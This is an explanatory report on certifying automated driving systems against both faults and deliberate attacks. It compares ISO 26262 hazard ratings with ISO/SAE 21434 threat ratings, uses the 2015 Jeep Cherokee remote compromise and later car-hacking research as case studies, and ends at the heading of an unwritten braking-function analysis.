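# Certifying automated driving against deliberate attack as well as faults

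## How car safety standards treat faults and attacks

Car makers design vehicle electronics to two international standards. ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers functional safety, or protecting people when a vehicle's electronics or software malfunction. ISO/SAE 21434, which ISO issued in 2021 with the engineering society SAE International, covers cybersecurity, or protecting people from attackers who exploit those electronics. The engineers who apply the standards have often worked separately, with different vocabularies and ways of rating danger.

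An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated operating conditions, such as certain streets in certain weather. When an ADS is driving, either a fault or an attack can make the car move in unintended ways that nobody aboard can correct. In a hostile takeover, an attacker determines how the car moves, either by commanding its controllers or by manipulating what its driving software perceives. ISO 26262 assumes a human driver, and ISO/SAE 21434 contains no requirements specific to driverless cars, so anyone who certifies an ADS has to extend both standards.

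### The driving stack

The driving stack is the chain of hardware and software between a car's sensors and its wheels. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes its classical form, a pipeline of modules. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), ultrasonic sensors and satellite positioning supply raw data. A localisation layer works out where the car is on a map. Perception software detects and classifies objects, finds the drivable road and estimates how fast everything around the car is moving. Prediction software forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds, planning software chooses a trajectory, and control software turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers can read the data that modules exchange, such as a list of detected objects, so they can trace a fault to one module and replace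 it without rebuilding the rest.

A car's functions run on electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that pass messages to one another over internal networks. A gateway ECU controls which outside units may send messages to which parts of the car. Cellular links, Bluetooth and the diagnostic port connect the car to outside devices and networks. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes a move from many single-purpose ECUs towards a few central computers with permanent external connections. Each connection gives an attacker a possible way in, and a central computer is a more valuable target than a window controller.

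In an end-to-end system, one trained model covers everything from perception to the driving decision. Early versions mapped a camera image straight to a steering angle. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that current systems instead keep internal representations of lanes, objects and occupied space, which engineers train together to improve the final plan. "Learned driving policy" is a broader term for any trained model that turns sensor data, or a description of the scene, into a planned path or control commands, including a model in the planning layer of a modular stack.

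Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, from 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network running from camera input to vehicle controls. In private cars it is not an ADS, because a driver must supervise it and remains responsible. Tesla's robotaxi pilot in Austin, Texas, which began in June 2025 with a safety driver in the passenger seat, used the same end-to-end design for all perception and planning. But modular stacks still dominated deployment at the start of 2026, according to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026).

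The choice of architecture changes what a certifier can examine. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that established methods of analysis need a system whose internal relationships are written down, whereas a trained model holds them implicitly in its weights and data. Validating a pre-trained component first does not solve this problem, because training it further for the driving task changes its weights and the earlier validation no longer applies.

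### Random failures and built-in faults

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems. It distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures.

A random hardware failure is a physical failure that occurs at an unpredictable time and follows a probability distribution. Examples include radiation upsetting a memory cell and a power transistor failing. Over a component's life, the failure rate follows a "bathtub curve". It is high at first while weak units fail, low and steady through the middle years, and then rises as parts wear out. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) represents the curve with a Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter equals 1 in the flat stretch. In that stretch, the component has a constant rate of λ failures per hour, and the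 chance that it fails within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt when λt is small. To calculate how likely a whole system is to fail, engineers can add the failure rates of its parts and multiply the failure probabilities of independent parts to find the chance that they fail together.

A systematic fault comes from an error in the design or the process, and it appears whenever its conditions occur. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access one variable at the same time. Every car with that software has the fault, and replacing a unit with another of the same design does not remove it. Probabilities describe such faults poorly, as *SISSA* (2024) notes, so ISO 26262 relies instead on written software safety requirements, verification of each software unit, integration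 tests and control of every change. The 2026 paper argues that measures built for random hardware failure are unsuited to software, and even less suited to machine-learning models, because counting failures does not uncover the design problem behind them.

A trained model can also misjudge a scene even when every part is working as designed. ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers this problem, and ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the safety standards to AI components.

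### Rating a hazard: the HARA

ISO 26262 decides how much rigour a function needs through a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, published a full worked example for automated lane centering, which analysts at the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center carried out. The analysts identified five vehicle-level hazards, among them steering too little and so letting the car leave its lane. They also wrote down 48 driving situations, which varied in speed, road type, manoeuvre and the presence of pedestrians. For a hazard in a given situation they rated three things:

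- Severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability), meaning how likely the car is to be in that situation. The analysts gave E4 to situations that fill more than a tenth of operating time.
- Controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable), meaning whether people can still avoid the harm once the malfunction has happened.

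A table in the standard converts the three classes into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least stringent, to D, the most stringent. A rating of QM, "quality management", is below A and means that ordinary quality processes suffice. For classes of 1 and above, the rating depends on the sum of the three class numbers: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM. Only S3, E4 and C3 together reach 10. A hazard that could kill may therefore be rated QM if the situation is rare and the driver can easily correct the error (S3, E1 and C2 add up to 6). Each hazard keeps the most stringent rating it receives in any situation.

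In one Volpe example, the car is travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, the lane-centering system steers too little, and the driver is not paying attention. The car would probably hit a rigid obstacle beside the road. The analysts rated this S3, E4, C3, which is ASIL D.

That rating depends on the driver being inattentive. Research cited in the study suggests that a disengaged driver needs about 0.7 seconds to begin steering after a warning, and perhaps ten seconds to return their attention to the road. The five hazards received ratings from ASIL B to ASIL D where the design kept the driver engaged, but all five received ASIL D where it did not, and at every higher level of automation.

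The analysts found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability for a car with no driver. They set it to C3 throughout, because some designs have no steering wheel or pedals and no rule requires makers to fit a backup system that could catch a failure. The ASIL then depends only on severity and exposure, so a car that handles its own failures gracefully gets the same rating as one that does not. Controllability still has some meaning, because ISO's definition refers to the "timely reactions of the persons involved", who can include a pedestrian who jumps clear, but that is a weak basis for a safety argument.

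Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose that the car's own fallback take over the driver's role. They would measure how reliably the system hands over to a backup and reaches a safe state, such as a stop on the shoulder, before the hazard's time limit runs out, and report the results separately for each operating condition and family of faults. They also want evidence on how well other road users can anticipate what the car will do. This approach makes sense for faults, but it works against an attacker only to the extent that the attacker cannot reach the backup, and a success rate measured by injecting faults does not show whether the attacker can.

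### The hardware target

An ASIL determines which requirements of ISO 26262 apply to a design. For random hardware failures, it also comes with a number, the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF). *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) defines this as the average probability per hour, over the item's operational lifetime, of a failure that violates a safety goal. A safety goal is a top-level requirement that engineers derive from the HARA, such as keeping the car in its lane while the system is engaged.

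For ASIL D, the target rate of residual hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) gives the same limit. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) uses FIT ("failures in time"), where 1 FIT is one fault in 10⁹ hours. It gives 10 FIT for ASIL D, which equals 10⁻⁸ per hour, and 100 FIT for ASIL C and B. Engineers divide the limit among the components that serve the same safety goal. If the main control unit accounts for 3 of the 10 FIT, the sensors, wiring and actuators have 7 left.

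If a car drives for 8,000 hours in its life, then at exactly 10⁻⁸ per hour the chance that a random hardware failure ever violates that safety goal is about 0.00008, or one in 12,500. No such target applies to the software on the same chip, including any trained model, at ASIL D or any other level.

### Rating an attack: the TARA

The counterpart of the HARA in ISO/SAE 21434 is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The standard illustrates it with a headlamp system, and *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) works through that example.

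The analyst first identifies the assets, which are the things worth protecting, and the property of each that an attacker might violate, which can be confidentiality, integrity or availability. In the example, one asset is the message used to request that the lamps be on, and the property is its integrity. A damage scenario describes the harm to road users if that property is violated. Here, the lamps go out while the car is travelling at medium speed at night, and the car hits a tree. A threat scenario names the cause, here a forged signal. An attack path traces how someone could carry out the threat, here from the navigation unit's Bluetooth connection through the gateway to the lamp's power switch.

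The analyst then rates the impact of the damage as negligible, moderate, major or severe, in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. The criteria for the safety category come from ISO 26262. Each attack path also gets an attack feasibility rating, an estimate of how easily someone could carry it out. ISO/SAE 21434 leaves the method open. One example method in its annex adds up points for five factors, with the values that Breier and Hou reproduce:

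| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

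The window of opportunity reflects how long and under what conditions the attacker can access the target. A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. If several paths lead to the same threat, the standard suggests rating the threat by the easiest one.

A matrix then combines feasibility with impact to give a risk value from 1, the lowest, to 5. The standard's example matrix, as Marques and colleagues give it, is this:

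| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The forged lamp signal has medium feasibility and severe impact, so its risk value is 4. A second threat in the example, flooding the network so that the high beams stop adjusting automatically, has low feasibility and moderate impact, so its risk value is 2. The manufacturer then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share (for instance, with a supplier or insurer) or retain each risk.

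Nothing in this procedure corresponds to exposure or controllability, and the result depends heavily on the analyst's choices. Breier and Hou show that a simpler method from the same annex, which considers only how close the attacker must get, rates the feasibility of every attack that needs physical access as very low, however weak the component. They also cite industry complaints that the five-factor method gives inconsistent results and that analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently. Attacks on trained driving models are even harder to rate. Schröder and Breier, whose work the same paper summarises, tried to measure the effort needed to attack such models and concluded that no single value could express it.

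### Why an attack has no failure rate

The TARA rates the feasibility of an attack, whereas the HARA's hardware analysis uses a probability of failure per hour. Under steady conditions, parts of one type fail at a consistent rate, so engineers can use past failures to predict future ones. They can't predict attacks this way, because attacks depend on what people know and want.

What attackers know can change overnight. Breier and Hou observe that the first person to break a type of component may need weeks or months, while a follower needs only the published procedure and the same equipment. In a made-up example on the five-factor scale, an attack before publication needs six months (17 points), an expert (6), restricted knowledge (3), unlimited access to a unit bought for the purpose (0) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 30 points, which is very low feasibility. After publication,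 the attack needs a week (1), a proficient person (3) and public knowledge (0), with the same access (0) and equipment (4). The total falls to 8 points, which is high feasibility. If the impact is severe, the risk value rises from 2 to 5 even though the car has not changed.

An attacker can also choose when a malfunction happens. *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham's paper on the cryptographic protocols computers use to identify one another, describes an opponent who makes a computer's answers wrong "at the most inconvenient possible moment". Such an opponent invalidates the HARA's use of exposure. A fatal and uncontrollable malfunction gets only ASIL A if it is dangerous solely in an E1 situation, because a random failure will hardly ever coincide with that situation, but someone who can cause the malfunction at will can wait for it.

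Redundancy also gives less protection against attacks than against random faults. If two independent channels each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a given trip, they fail together about once in 100 million trips. That figure no longer holds when one attacker can reach both channels, because the failures are not independent. Similarly, if a million cars are on the road and each has a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, one of them fails about every hundred hours. But if they all share a software weakness that an attacker can reach over a network, all of them are at risk in the same hour. Such a weakness resembles a systematic fault in that every copy of the software has it, but a systematic fault has no effect until its conditions happen to occur, while an attacker can create the conditions deliberately.

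Some engineers estimate failure probabilities for driving software from its operating records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) treat each decision by a safety monitor as one trial and use the counts of correct and wrong decisions to bound the monitor's error rate. Their model assumes that the trials come from a stable pattern of use, and they acknowledge that successive decisions are only approximately independent even in ordinary traffic. An attacker tries to create situations outside that pattern, so a long record of safe driving, though good evidence about the traffic the cars met, is weak evidence about attackers they have not met.

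A feasibility rating avoids these problems because it measures the effort an attack would take without estimating how many people want to make that effort. An attack rated highly feasible may never happen, and the rating cannot be converted into a rate comparable with 10⁻⁸ per hour.

### What certification means

The car industry uses "certification" for several arrangements. Under type approval, which Europe and many other countries use, an authority approves a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which set performance tests that a car passes or fails, and the regulator does not approve the design in advance. A management-system certificate covers a company's processes rather than a particular car. According to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang,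 Zhang and colleagues, 2025), UN Regulation No. 155 requires a manufacturer to obtain a certificate for its cyber security management system (CSMS), the processes by which it handles cyber risk over a vehicle's life, and then an approval for each vehicle type. ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 are voluntary standards. Following them does not by itself permit anyone to sell a car, though authorities and courts may consider whether a manufacturer did so.

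A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can combine a hardware failure rate, a test record and an analysis of attacks, explaining how each supports the conclusion. The counterpart in ISO/SAE 21434 is the cybersecurity case, an argument that an item or component is adequately secure. Makers can write the two documents separately, but *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it leaves out the impact of security. The paper also rejects the old assumption that purpose-built hardware, or isolation from outside networks, protects a safety system from attack.

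## The 2015 Jeep Cherokee compromise and the remote attacks found since

In July 2015 security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek disabled the transmission and brakes of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network while a journalist was driving it. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles the same week. It is one of the best-documented attacks on production cars, because the researchers, the manufacturer and the US regulator each published an account.

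### Attacks before the Jeep

Most cars' ECUs exchange messages over a shared line called a controller area network (CAN). Every unit on it receives every message and has no built-in way to check who sent it. In 2010 computer scientists at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego showed that anyone who could send messages on this network could stop a car's engine and interfere with its brakes. Critics replied that an attacker who could plug a cable into the car could just as easily cut the brake lines.

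The same groups then looked for ways to break into a car's systems from outside. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues (2011), in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, compromised a mass-production sedan through mechanics' diagnostic equipment, the CD player, Bluetooth and the cellular connection. They took over two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and made both chime with a single command, choosing a chime for safety. They also unlocked and started the car remotely, so that an accomplice could drive it back and forth without a key, and streamed conversations from the cabin. From any unit they compromised, they could send messages to the engine and brakes, with the effects they had shown in 2010. They knew of no such attacks outside research.

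Almost every flaw the researchers found lay where code from one organisation met code from another. Carmakers buy many electronic units as finished parts, built to a specification, and then connect them. A supplier's software can meet its specification and still be unsafe in the car, because the code that calls it was written with a wrong assumption about what it does. Testing each unit on its own is unlikely to reveal the problem.

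Miller, then at Twitter, and Valasek, of the security firm IOActive, also began with a wired attack, describing in 2013 how a laptop plugged into a Toyota Prius and a Ford Escape could make the cars brake suddenly or swerve. They could control the steering because automatic parking and lane keeping require the steering ECU to accept commands from the car's network. Toyota replied that its concern was attacks from wireless devices outside the car. Miller told Scientific American, in *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* (2015), that replies like this were why the pair set out to attack a car remotely.

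### What they did to the Jeep

For *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) compared the electronics of many models and chose the 2014 Jeep Cherokee. It had many wireless connections, a simple internal network and several driver-assistance features that could brake or steer, and it fitted their budget.

The attack worked on an unmodified car and required no action from the driver. The attacker could be anywhere in the United States, provided the car was switched on and within range of its mobile carrier, Sprint. The attacker got in through the head unit, the radio and touchscreen in the dashboard, which had its own cellular connection and links to both of the car's internal networks.

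Control of the head unit let the researchers operate the radio, air conditioning and display and see the car's location, but it didn't let them operate the brakes. A separate chip inside the unit acted as a gateway to the car's internal networks, and they had to replace its software before they could send their own messages. The chip accepted the replacement without checking where it came from. In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, Miller (2019) thinks that if the chip had checked, the two would probably have stopped there and published only the takeover of the radio.

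*Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, published by the FBI and NHTSA in March 2016, lists the effects by speed. At any speed the researchers could operate the door locks and turn signals, and interfere with the tachometer, radio, air conditioning and satellite navigation. At 5 to 10 mph they could also shut down the engine, disable the brakes and turn the steering wheel. The list omits the transmission, but *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), a notice from CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software flaws, includes it. The notice draws on a *Wired* report by Andy Greenberg, the journalist driving the car, who had to stop and restart it to get the transmission back. At that stage the researchers could turn the wheel only in reverse. When they cut the brakes, the car slid into a ditch as Greenberg pumped the pedal.

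The attack gave the researchers only partial control of the Jeep. They could take functions away from the driver and, at low speed, turn the steering wheel, but they could not drive it along a route they chose. Miller's 2019 article describes control of "steering and braking at speed", which goes further than the FBI and NHTSA's account of the remote attack and fits better with work the researchers did a year after it.

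### Steering at speed, with a cable

In August 2016 Miller and Valasek returned to the same model of Jeep and showed that they could turn the wheel sharply while the car was moving, set the parking brake and interfere with the cruise control. Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* explains that they needed a laptop plugged into the diagnostic port, a car without the 2015 security update, and altered software that switched off some of the car's safety checks. Fiat Chrysler pointed out that they had found no new way to break in remotely. Engadget's security writer, Violet Blue, dismissed the work as no danger to the public, since the victim would have to cooperate throughout.

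That criticism is fair for ordinary drivers of patched Jeeps. Nobody showed the remote entry of 2015 and the steering of 2016 working together on one car. But the follow-up also showed that the steering motor had always been able to turn the wheel at speed. Software checks had prevented this in the original attack, and the attackers later got past them by changing the software.

An ADS cannot rely on such checks in the same way. In a car that a person drives, the steering ECU can refuse most computer-generated steering commands above parking speed because the car rarely needs them. When an ADS is driving, every steering command comes from a computer at every speed, so the ECU needs another way to distinguish the driving computer's commands from an intruder's, such as cryptographic authentication. An attacker who controls the driving computer would get past that too.

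### The block and the recall

Fiat Chrysler's American company, FCA US, had known of a weakness for eighteen months. FCA US (2015) told the regulator that an outside firm found it in January 2014 during a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system. A communications port had been "unintentionally left" open, so the radio would accept commands from unauthenticated senders. The supplier started on a fix immediately, and improvements went into new 2015-model cars from July 2014. Owners of 2013 and 2014 models received no fix until July 2015. Miller and Valasek had told the company in October 2014 that they would present their work at the Black Hat security conference the following August.

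FCA US released the update on 16 July 2015 as a product improvement. The *ODI Resume* (2015) from NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation records that the agency received the researchers' report on 20 July. On 21 July, the *Wired* article appeared and NHTSA asked the company to treat the update as a safety recall. Sprint tested a block on the open port in one market on 22 July and extended it nationwide on 23 July.

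The block ended attacks from a distance without owners having to do anything, but attacks from close by were still possible. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) puts the remaining range at about 30 metres and the share of owners at risk at about 3%, those who subscribed to the car's Wi-Fi hotspot. That is still some 42,000 cars, and the FBI and NHTSA gave the short-range weaknesses as the reason the recall remained necessary.

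The recall covered 1,416,903 vehicles by the company's final count, and a second recall in August added 7,810 Jeep Renegades. FCA US mailed owners a USB stick with the new software, which they could also download or have installed by a dealer. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) puts the recall at 38% complete (537,305 vehicles) in the October 2015 report, 68% in January 2016 and 98.6% in July 2017. Sprint had cut off distant attackers from the whole fleet in two days. Makers now send many updates over the air, which is faster, but attackers would also like to control the update channel.

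Whether the car had a "defect" was disputed. A committee at FCA US decided on 23 July that the vulnerability was not one under US safety law, and FCA US's *Statement* (2015) said the next day that "No defect has been found". Yet FCA US's letter to owners, *Radio Security Vulnerability*, states that the company has decided that a safety defect exists, the wording federal rules prescribe for recall letters. NHTSA saw an unreasonable risk to safety because an attacker could manipulate critical controls, a huge number of vehicles was exposed, and the researchers were about to publish most of their work, which made exploitation likely. Its administrator, Mark Rosekind, called the recall an important precedent for the industry, as The Washington Times (2015) reported.

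### Rare skill and long physical access

Fiat Chrysler objected mainly that the attack had required "unique and extensive technical knowledge", prolonged physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write code. This accurately describes the research. The FBI and NHTSA noted that the work took several months, and Valasek and Miller call it the culmination of three years' work.

But the objection concerns the effort of finding the attack, and repeating it took far less. The researchers had long physical access to Miller's own Jeep, a model anyone else could have bought. Miller wrote that once the code existed, the pair could have compromised any of 1.4 million vehicles from his living room.

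ISO/SAE 21434 did not exist in 2015, but an analyst using the five-factor scale in its annex could well have agreed with the company. The research before publication scores roughly 17 points for up to six months' work, 8 for multiple experts, 0 for public knowledge, 0 for unlimited access to a car they owned and 4 for specialised equipment. The total is 29, which means very low feasibility. Even with severe impact, the risk value is only 2 out of 5, which a manufacturer might reasonably accept. A more cautious analyst who counted one expert and standard equipment would get 23 points, low feasibility and a risk value of 3.

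Neither score reflects that one successful effort gives an attacker access to every car of the type. NHTSA did consider this when it cited the number of vehicles affected as a reason for the recall. CERT/CC advised makers to plan for skilled and possibly well-funded attackers who arrive over a network, and to isolate safety-critical systems from entertainment and communications units.

### Why a fault analysis misses the case

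A HARA starts from malfunctions. For a car radio, these might be a blank screen, a sudden loud noise or a loss of sound. The worst outcome is a distracted driver, so the radio would receive a low rating and undemanding requirements. The analysis would not lead anyone to consider whether the radio could affect the brakes.

No component in the Jeep broke, and most worked as designed. The radio accepted commands because its configuration allowed it to, and the gateway chip installed new software because it had no check to reject it. The brake and steering ECUs carried out messages that were in the correct format. The open port was a systematic fault, but it had no effect in ordinary driving.

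FCA US reported no crashes, injuries, complaints or warranty claims connected with the weakness, although some of the cars had been on the road for three years. Three clean years across a large fleet would be strong evidence of safety for a part that wears out, but for an open port they show only that nobody had yet used it or that any use had gone unnoticed.

The recall paperwork was also a poor fit for a security flaw. The standard report has a field for the estimated percentage of vehicles with the defect, which is useful when a bad batch of bolts has reached only some cars. FCA US entered 1%, or about 14,000 cars, although every car with that software was vulnerable. The company left the field for the cause blank.

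NHTSA then looked for signs that someone had exploited the flaw. Its *ODI Resume* (2016), which closed the inquiry, counts 30 complaints or field reports that blamed hacking. Owners had filed 26 of them after the *Wired* article, mostly about radios, navigation or air conditioning. Three were about stalled engines and one was about sudden acceleration. None involved the steering and braking effects the researchers had shown, and investigators confirmed no case of hacking.

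This finding is weaker than it sounds because, as Miller recalled, the attack left almost no forensic evidence. He and Valasek attacked their Jeep successfully hundreds of times and reprogrammed its ECUs tens of times, but the car never reported anything unusual to Chrysler. Without such records, investigators were unlikely to find an attack. Any certification that relies on data from cars in service must first establish that the cars can detect an attack.

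The inquiry confirmed what Checkoway and colleagues had observed in 2011, that a weakness can arise from how components are combined. NHTSA found that the radios that their manufacturer, Harman, had sold to other carmakers were not vulnerable, according to SC Media. The weakness therefore arose from the particular combination of radio, settings and mobile network in Fiat Chrysler's cars.

### Fleet arithmetic

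Suppose 1.4 million cars just meet the ASIL D hardware target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for one safety goal, and each drives for one hour a day. The expected number of failures is

1,400,000 × 1 hour × 10⁻⁸ per hour = 0.014 per day,

or about one every 71 days across the whole fleet, and about five a year. If each car has ten such safety goals, there is one failure a week. These failures are scattered over different days and places, and most happen where the driver or the surrounding traffic can cope. An engineer can study the first few and recall the part before many more occur.

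A remotely reachable flaw exposes all 1.4 million cars at once. If each car is driven an hour a day, about 58,000 are running at any moment on average, and the Jeep attack worked on cars that were running. At 0.014 a day, random failures would take about 11,400 years to affect 58,000 cars.

If a single attack could disable the brakes of every running car, a one in 11,400 chance each year of somebody carrying it out would add as many expected failures as random hardware faults do. Nobody can measure a probability that small for a human decision, so a certifier cannot show that the risk of attack is below the hardware target.

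These figures are upper limits, and an exposed car is not necessarily harmed. Valasek and Miller estimated the number of vulnerable vehicles in the hundreds of thousands, fewer than the company recalled. If 300,000 cars were vulnerable, an average of 12,500 would be running at any moment. The researchers also demonstrated their attack only on single cars. Still, the 2011 experiment had already shown that one command could reach two distant cars, and reaching many would mostly take more time.

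The HARA doesn't account for this multiplication. It rates a hazard in one car, so the result is the same whether a model sells a thousand units or a million. The example risk matrix in ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't include fleet size either.

### Later research on production cars

The closest successor to the Jeep work came in 2016, when Keen Security Lab, a Chinese group, remotely compromised a Tesla Model S and applied its brakes while it was moving. As in the Jeep, a gateway between the entertainment system and the car's internal network accepted new software without verifying it. Tesla then added code signing, a cryptographic check that software comes from the maker. Miller could not find out how many other manufacturers had done the same, because they did not publish that information. He was disappointed that no other group had produced comparable work by 2019.

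Keen later studied BMW cars. *0 Days And Mitigations Roadways To Exploit And Secure Connected BMW Cars* reports that Keen's researchers ran their own code on the head unit through physical connections such as USB, and on the communications unit remotely, over a mobile network they had set up. BMW confirmed the findings and issued fixes. Running code on those units gives an attacker a way into the car, but the attacker would still have to get from there to the brakes or steering.

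Most published work since then has covered the units through which an attacker might enter a vehicle. Pwn2Own Automotive is a contest that pays researchers for demonstrating previously unreported flaws. At the January 2026 event in Tokyo, contestants disclosed 76 flaws and earned $1,047,000, a little under $14,000 a flaw, according to Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*. Trend Micro's *Discovering critical vulnerabilities across connected vehicles, EV chargers, and automotive systems* lists electric vehicle chargers, entertainment systems and car operating systems among the targets. On the last day, every entry was against a charger or an entertainment unit. The results are good evidence that such units contain many undiscovered flaws and that finding them is affordable. They provide little evidence about whether an attacker could get from a unit to the steering or brakes, since a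 radio tested on a bench is not connected to either.

PCA Cyber Security, a Hungarian firm that tests vehicles, found a Bluetooth weakness in cars on the road and named it PerfektBlue. An attacker who had paired a phone with a car could use it to run software on the car's entertainment system. The victim had to approve the pairing, and PCA says the flaw is now fixed. In July 2026, *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported a weakness that gave access to the locks of models from brands including Honda, Toyota and Jeep.

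McManus (2026), in *Hackers podem tomar o controle do seu carro com um ataque cibernético?*, reports for the BBC that a separate PCA study showed an attacker can sometimes pass from the entertainment system to critical functions such as steering. How often this is possible depends on how well the maker has separated the two. Tamás Pentz, who heads the firm's intelligence work, doubts that anyone can separate them completely, because a parking assistant needs both the screen and the ability to move the car. In 2011, Checkoway and colleagues similarly advised against relying on physically isolated networks. An ADS has more such links, since passengers will expect to choose a destination or ask the car to stop from a screen or a phone.

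### Makers' online services

Many recent attacks go through the service that connects owners' phones to their cars, not through the car's own software. In September 2024 Sam Curry and three other researchers described flaws in Kia's web systems that had let them locate, unlock and start most recent Kias using only the number plate. In January 2025 Curry and Shubham Shah reported that an employee website for Subaru's Starlink service had let them locate, unlock and start cars in the United States, Canada and Japan, and see a year of each car's location history. Both companies fixed the flaws before the researchers published.

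The same thing happened again in 2026, when two researchers got into two carmakers' online systems and could open the doors and start the engine of any of the companies' connected cars in several regions, according to Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock*. The causes included administrator passwords that the carmakers had written into software where users could read them.

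The researchers could not steer, brake or drive the car away by remote command in any of these cases. They could access personal data and control the locks and ignition, which is enough for stalking or theft. But the reach was greater than in the Jeep case, because the attacker did not need to defeat any protection in the vehicle. The car received a valid command from its manufacturer's own server, so code signing and a well-built gateway would not have stopped the attack.

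What an attacker gains this way depends on what the maker allows its own server to do. Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026) describes an Australian demonstration in which the team simulated the access a manufacturer already has to a connected pickup, without trying to break in. Paganini's *A BYD Shark 6 Hack Shows the Risks of Connected Cars* (2026) lists the lights, the audio and surveillance of the cabin among the things the team controlled. If a maker's server could also send driving instructions, someone with a stolen administrator password could control the vehicle's motion. UN Regulation No. 155 now obliges manufacturers to consider their servers as well as their cars.

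University of Gothenburg researchers warn that the weak points have moved from cars' own computers to the apps and cloud services around them (*Uppkopplade bilar sårbara för hackerattacker*). McRae (2026), in *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*, reports that more than a third of connected-car software flaws come from outside apps, websites and cloud services. Most of the flaws therefore come from elsewhere, so a certifier cannot neglect the vehicle either.

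### Attacks outside research

As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed case of an attacker outside research remotely steering, braking or accelerating a moving car. Pentz told the BBC that most vulnerabilities appear only in research and that no such attacks are on record, either because criminals lack the technical means or because the return is low. His firm sells security testing and would gain from a more alarming answer, which makes this one more credible. Either reason could change, though, and 83% of car software developers in a 2026 survey thought it likely that vehicles would be significant targets within three years.

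Criminals attack cars electronically for profit. In 2023 thieves stole security researcher Ian Tabor's car by reaching its electronics through the wiring behind a headlight. In January 2026 attackers hit the computer systems of Delta, a Russian car alarm company, and some customers could no longer unlock or start their cars with its app. The theft required physical access to the car, while the Delta attack affected many owners at once but never reached a steering or brake controller.

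A report from Russia comes closer to an exception. The notes to Smashing Security's *How hackers turned Russian cars into pumpkins* (2026), a podcast episode from November, describe the driver of a new Chinese SUV whose dashboard goes dark on the road. Ten minutes later a stranger phones and demands $550 to return the car's digital key. If the account is accurate, someone other than a researcher has interfered with a car in use to extort money. But the notes give no sign that the attacker steered or braked the car.

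That fits the forecast in Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* (2026), which describes remote driving as much harder than headlines suggest and predicts mass disabling and data theft instead. Disabling a car with a driver is mainly an economic threat, because the driver can usually coast to the roadside. If a driverless car loses its computers at motorway speed, stopping safely depends on a backup that the same attacker may also be able to reach.

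## One braking function analysed for faults and for attacks

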